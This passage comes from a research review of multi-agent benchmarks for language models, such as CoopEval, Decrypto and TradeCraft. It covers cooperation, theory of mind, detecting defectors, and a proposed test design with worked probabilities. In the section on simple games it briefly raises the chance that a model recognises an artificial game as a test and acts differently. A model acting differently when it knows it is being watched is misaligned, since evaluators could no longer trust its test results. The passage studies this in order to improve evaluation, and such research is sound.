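High cooperation can be just as uninformative. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". If half the partners in a pool reciprocate and half always defect, an agent that chooses at random cooperates 50% of the time. So does an agent that identifies every partner correctly, cooperates with the reciprocators and defects against the rest. The cooperation rate alone therefore can't show which agent detected its partners' behaviour.

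Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games in several ways. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score | What an agent needs to know about its partner in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | Nothing |
| Reputation, with the records of the partner's own partners | 0.23 | What its record implies about its next move |
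| Reputation, with only the partner's record | 0.32 | What its record implies about its next move |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 | How it will respond to the agent's moves |
| Mediator | 0.70 | Nothing, if the mediator is well designed |
| Contract | 0.80 | Nothing, if the contract is well designed |

In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1. A mediator can have a similar effect if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for the one who delegated when only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and is better when the partner also delegates.

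In the repeated game, the best choice depends on the partner. After each round, the chance of another is four in five, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points and steady defection earns 7. Against a constant defector, cooperation earns 0 and defection earns 5.

The models scored highest with the two arrangements that can remove any need to understand the partner and, among the altered games, lowest where they had to interpret a stranger's record. Their written reasoning fits this pattern, since 58% of it under the reputation rules expressed uncertainty about what other players intended or would do. Tewolde offers a related explanation, that contracts spell out the changed incentives while a history takes work to interpret. The pattern is only suggestive, because reputation prompts also contain more information and the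 gap between the two reputation scores is smaller than the uncertainty around either.

Selection can raise the cooperation rate without improving any model's judgement. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. In the repeated game, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 because the less successful models largely disappeared and those that remained cooperated with one another.

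The benchmark's most useful figures for detecting defection are the cooperation rates after each kind of move by the partner. Under the reputation rules, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Tit-for-tat would also defect if it could see the partner's record. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. This difference may come from the round being played rather than from a failure of simple reciprocity. Partners have no history only in the first round, and by the second a model may have met a defector and come to trust everyone less.

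In a follow-up experiment that Tewolde describes, language models generally cooperated more when they received a score indicating that their partner made similar decisions to their own. It made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or a random control. The models were responding to the score itself, so a tester who looked only at cooperation rates might have wrongly concluded that they recognised partners similar to themselves.

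### Decrypto and TradeCraft

Two more recent benchmarks focus on the partner's knowledge or goals. Decrypto is a word game for two allies and an eavesdropper. The allies share four secret keywords. One ally receives a code such as 3-1-4 and gives a hint for each of the third, first and fourth keywords, and the other has to work out the code from the hints. The eavesdropper hears the hints but doesn't know the keywords. A good hint is clear to the ally but obscure to the eavesdropper, so the player giving it has to consider what each of them knows.

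*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* reports that language models did worse on key measures of play than both people and simple programs based on word embeddings. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for related words, so these programs can find a related word without modeling the listener. A good result in the game is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind.

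Decrypto also includes versions of two classic cognitive science experiments, which test three separate abilities. The reasoning models did significantly worse than older models on these tests, so progress in general reasoning doesn't necessarily carry over to such tasks. Decrypto doesn't test whether agents can detect defection, because each player knows from the start who its ally is.

*TradeCraft*, a 2026 benchmark, requires agents to infer more. Players trade and combine items, each trying to be the first to make a target item. They can see each other's items but not each other's targets. Before each trade, an agent rates how useful every item is for its own target, from 0 to 10. It may also have to estimate its opponent's ratings, and the ratings its opponent would attribute to it. The tester can compare these estimates with what the opponent reported.

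The experiments used GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, each playing against a copy of itself in 20 set tasks. Asking the models to estimate their opponent's ratings changed how they traded, and asking for deeper levels had opposite effects in different models. The questions therefore influence the behavior being tested, as they did when small models had to predict their opponent's next move in the prisoner's dilemma.

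Most of the other benchmarks don't check an agent's estimates against its opponent's state. This one does, but it relies on the opponent model's own report, which may poorly describe what that model is pursuing. Guessing is also easier because the opponent is a copy of the agent. If the agent suspects that its opponent wants to make a sword, it can work out how it would rate the items itself and will probably come close to the copy's answer. Scripted opponents with different preferences would remove both problems.

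### Whether to keep using simple games

At a workshop in January 2026, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on AI researchers to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*). The prisoner's dilemma is an obvious candidate, and there are four good arguments against another round of it.

Results from small games may not carry over to real work because the games are so unlike it, but in richer simulations it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and their training data includes text about the classic games. A model that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate by mistake, which could falsely reassure people about how a more capable successor will behave. A model may also recognise an artificial game as a test and act differently.

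The alternative is to study the separate properties that shape how agents treat one another, such as whether an agent can predict many different kinds of partner, how well it judges who is trustworthy, what it assumes about strangers, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would measure each property with a variety of tasks, study separately how each one affects what happens in a group, and use whole simulations mainly to check the resulting predictions.

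Theory of mind is one of these properties, and simple games are still useful for measuring it. In a small game the tester can calculate the best response, write down every plausible rival rule, and work out what an ideal observer would believe after each round. Nobody can work out exactly what an agent should believe about a fruit seller in Concordia after three rounds of haggling. The four arguments are strongest against judging an agent by its cooperation rate, and much weaker against using a game to measure theory of mind when the moves have new labels and the tester controls the partners' programs.

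The argument about incompetence is also somewhat weaker now, because the models in *CoopEval* mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by strategic equilibrium, as a goal-directed player should in these games. The worries about real work and about models recognising a test remain. An agent that detects a defector in a matrix game might still miss one in a shared codebase, so a tester needs both kinds of task.

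Properties are difficult to study because the results depend on how researchers define them. If they define theory of mind as predicting a partner's next move, a program that just counts how often the partner makes each move may have a good deal of it.

### What the benchmarks would need

The table summarises the benchmarks. The fourth column gives a rule or routine that could do well without representing a partner's internal state.

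| Benchmark | What it scores | Unfamiliar partners? | Rule that could score well | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Average reward of the trained agents | Yes, but from known classes in the contest | Forgiving tit-for-tat; policies written for each world | 8 of 23 contest teams beat the best baseline |
| Hanabi | Shared score out of 25 | Only if the tester arranges it | A code agreed in advance | Near-maximum scores with familiar partners, often poor ones with strangers |
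| Overcooked | Value of dishes served | Yes, in Melting Pot's version | "Leave a task to whoever is closer" | Baselines close to random with strangers |
| SymmToM | Information gained and shared, plus a bonus | No | "Go to the centre and recite everything" | The routine beat the oracle by 92% when pieces outnumbered agents |
| GovSim | Survival of a shared resource | No, usually copies of one model | "Take a tenth of the stock" | Best survival rate below 54% in 2024 |
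| Concordia | Success in mixed-motive stories | Yes | "Look for the cooperative option" | Mean of 0.426 with Gemma 2 |
| CoopEval | Points earned | Other models, and copies | Defect in single games; tit-for-tat in repeated ones | Recent models defect in single games; 0.80 with contracts |
| Decrypto | Getting codes to an ally but not an eavesdropper | Varies, with some human partners | Choosing related words by their embeddings | Models behind people and simple programs |
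| TradeCraft | Crafting a secret target, and accuracy of estimates | No, copies of one model | "Assume the opponent would rate items as I do" | Deeper questions had opposite effects in different models |

None of these benchmarks measures status. Melting Pot's Chicken games come closest, since some bots always insist and the focal agent does best by yielding to them. But those bots insist against everyone, so they have no rank relative to one another. Concordia's strike scenario includes a boss, but that is a formal role. A tester could adapt the eight-player version of Chicken by ranking the bots. Each bot would insist against those below it and yield to those above it, and the focal agent would watch some of their contests before playing.

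*CoopEval*'s reputation games need the fewest changes to test whether agents detect dispositions. They already show an agent its partner's last three rounds and, in the fuller version, the records of the players that partner met. They mainly lack a partner whose disposition the tester knows. The tester could supply one by replacing the other language models with two kinds of program. A choosy partner would cooperate nine times in ten with players with a record of cooperating, and one time in ten with those with a record of defecting. An even-handed partner would cooperate two times in three with any player.

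The tester can then match the cues by using two partners, X and Y, that have each met two cooperators and one defector, and have each cooperated twice and defected once. X defected against the defector, while Y defected against one of the cooperators. If the two kinds of program are equally common, X is choosy with probability 0.729/(0.729 + 0.148) ≈ 0.83, and Y with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.148) ≈ 0.06.

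The focal agent's expectations should now depend on its own record. If it has a record of cooperating, X will cooperate with it with probability 0.86 and Y with probability 0.68. If it has a record of defecting, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.63. Asking the agent to forecast these probabilities measures literal theory of mind, and letting it choose its partner measures functional theory of mind. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth 2 extra points whatever the agent does, so the agent should choose X if it has a record of cooperating and Y if it has a record of defecting. An agent that just prefers partners with a good reputation will choose the same partner in both cases.

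A counting rule could still pass by looking up how each partner treated players with a record like the agent's own. The transfer check in the design checklist would be a harder test for this rule, and *CoopEval* already has three other games to use for that check.

The last addition is a partner switch. Partway through a run, the tester replaces the program behind X with one drawn at random from the same two kinds, and announces the switch in half the runs. An agent that is told about the switch should immediately change its forecast for X to 0.78 if its own record is good and 0.38 if it is bad. An agent that isn't told should change its forecast only as X's behavior changes.
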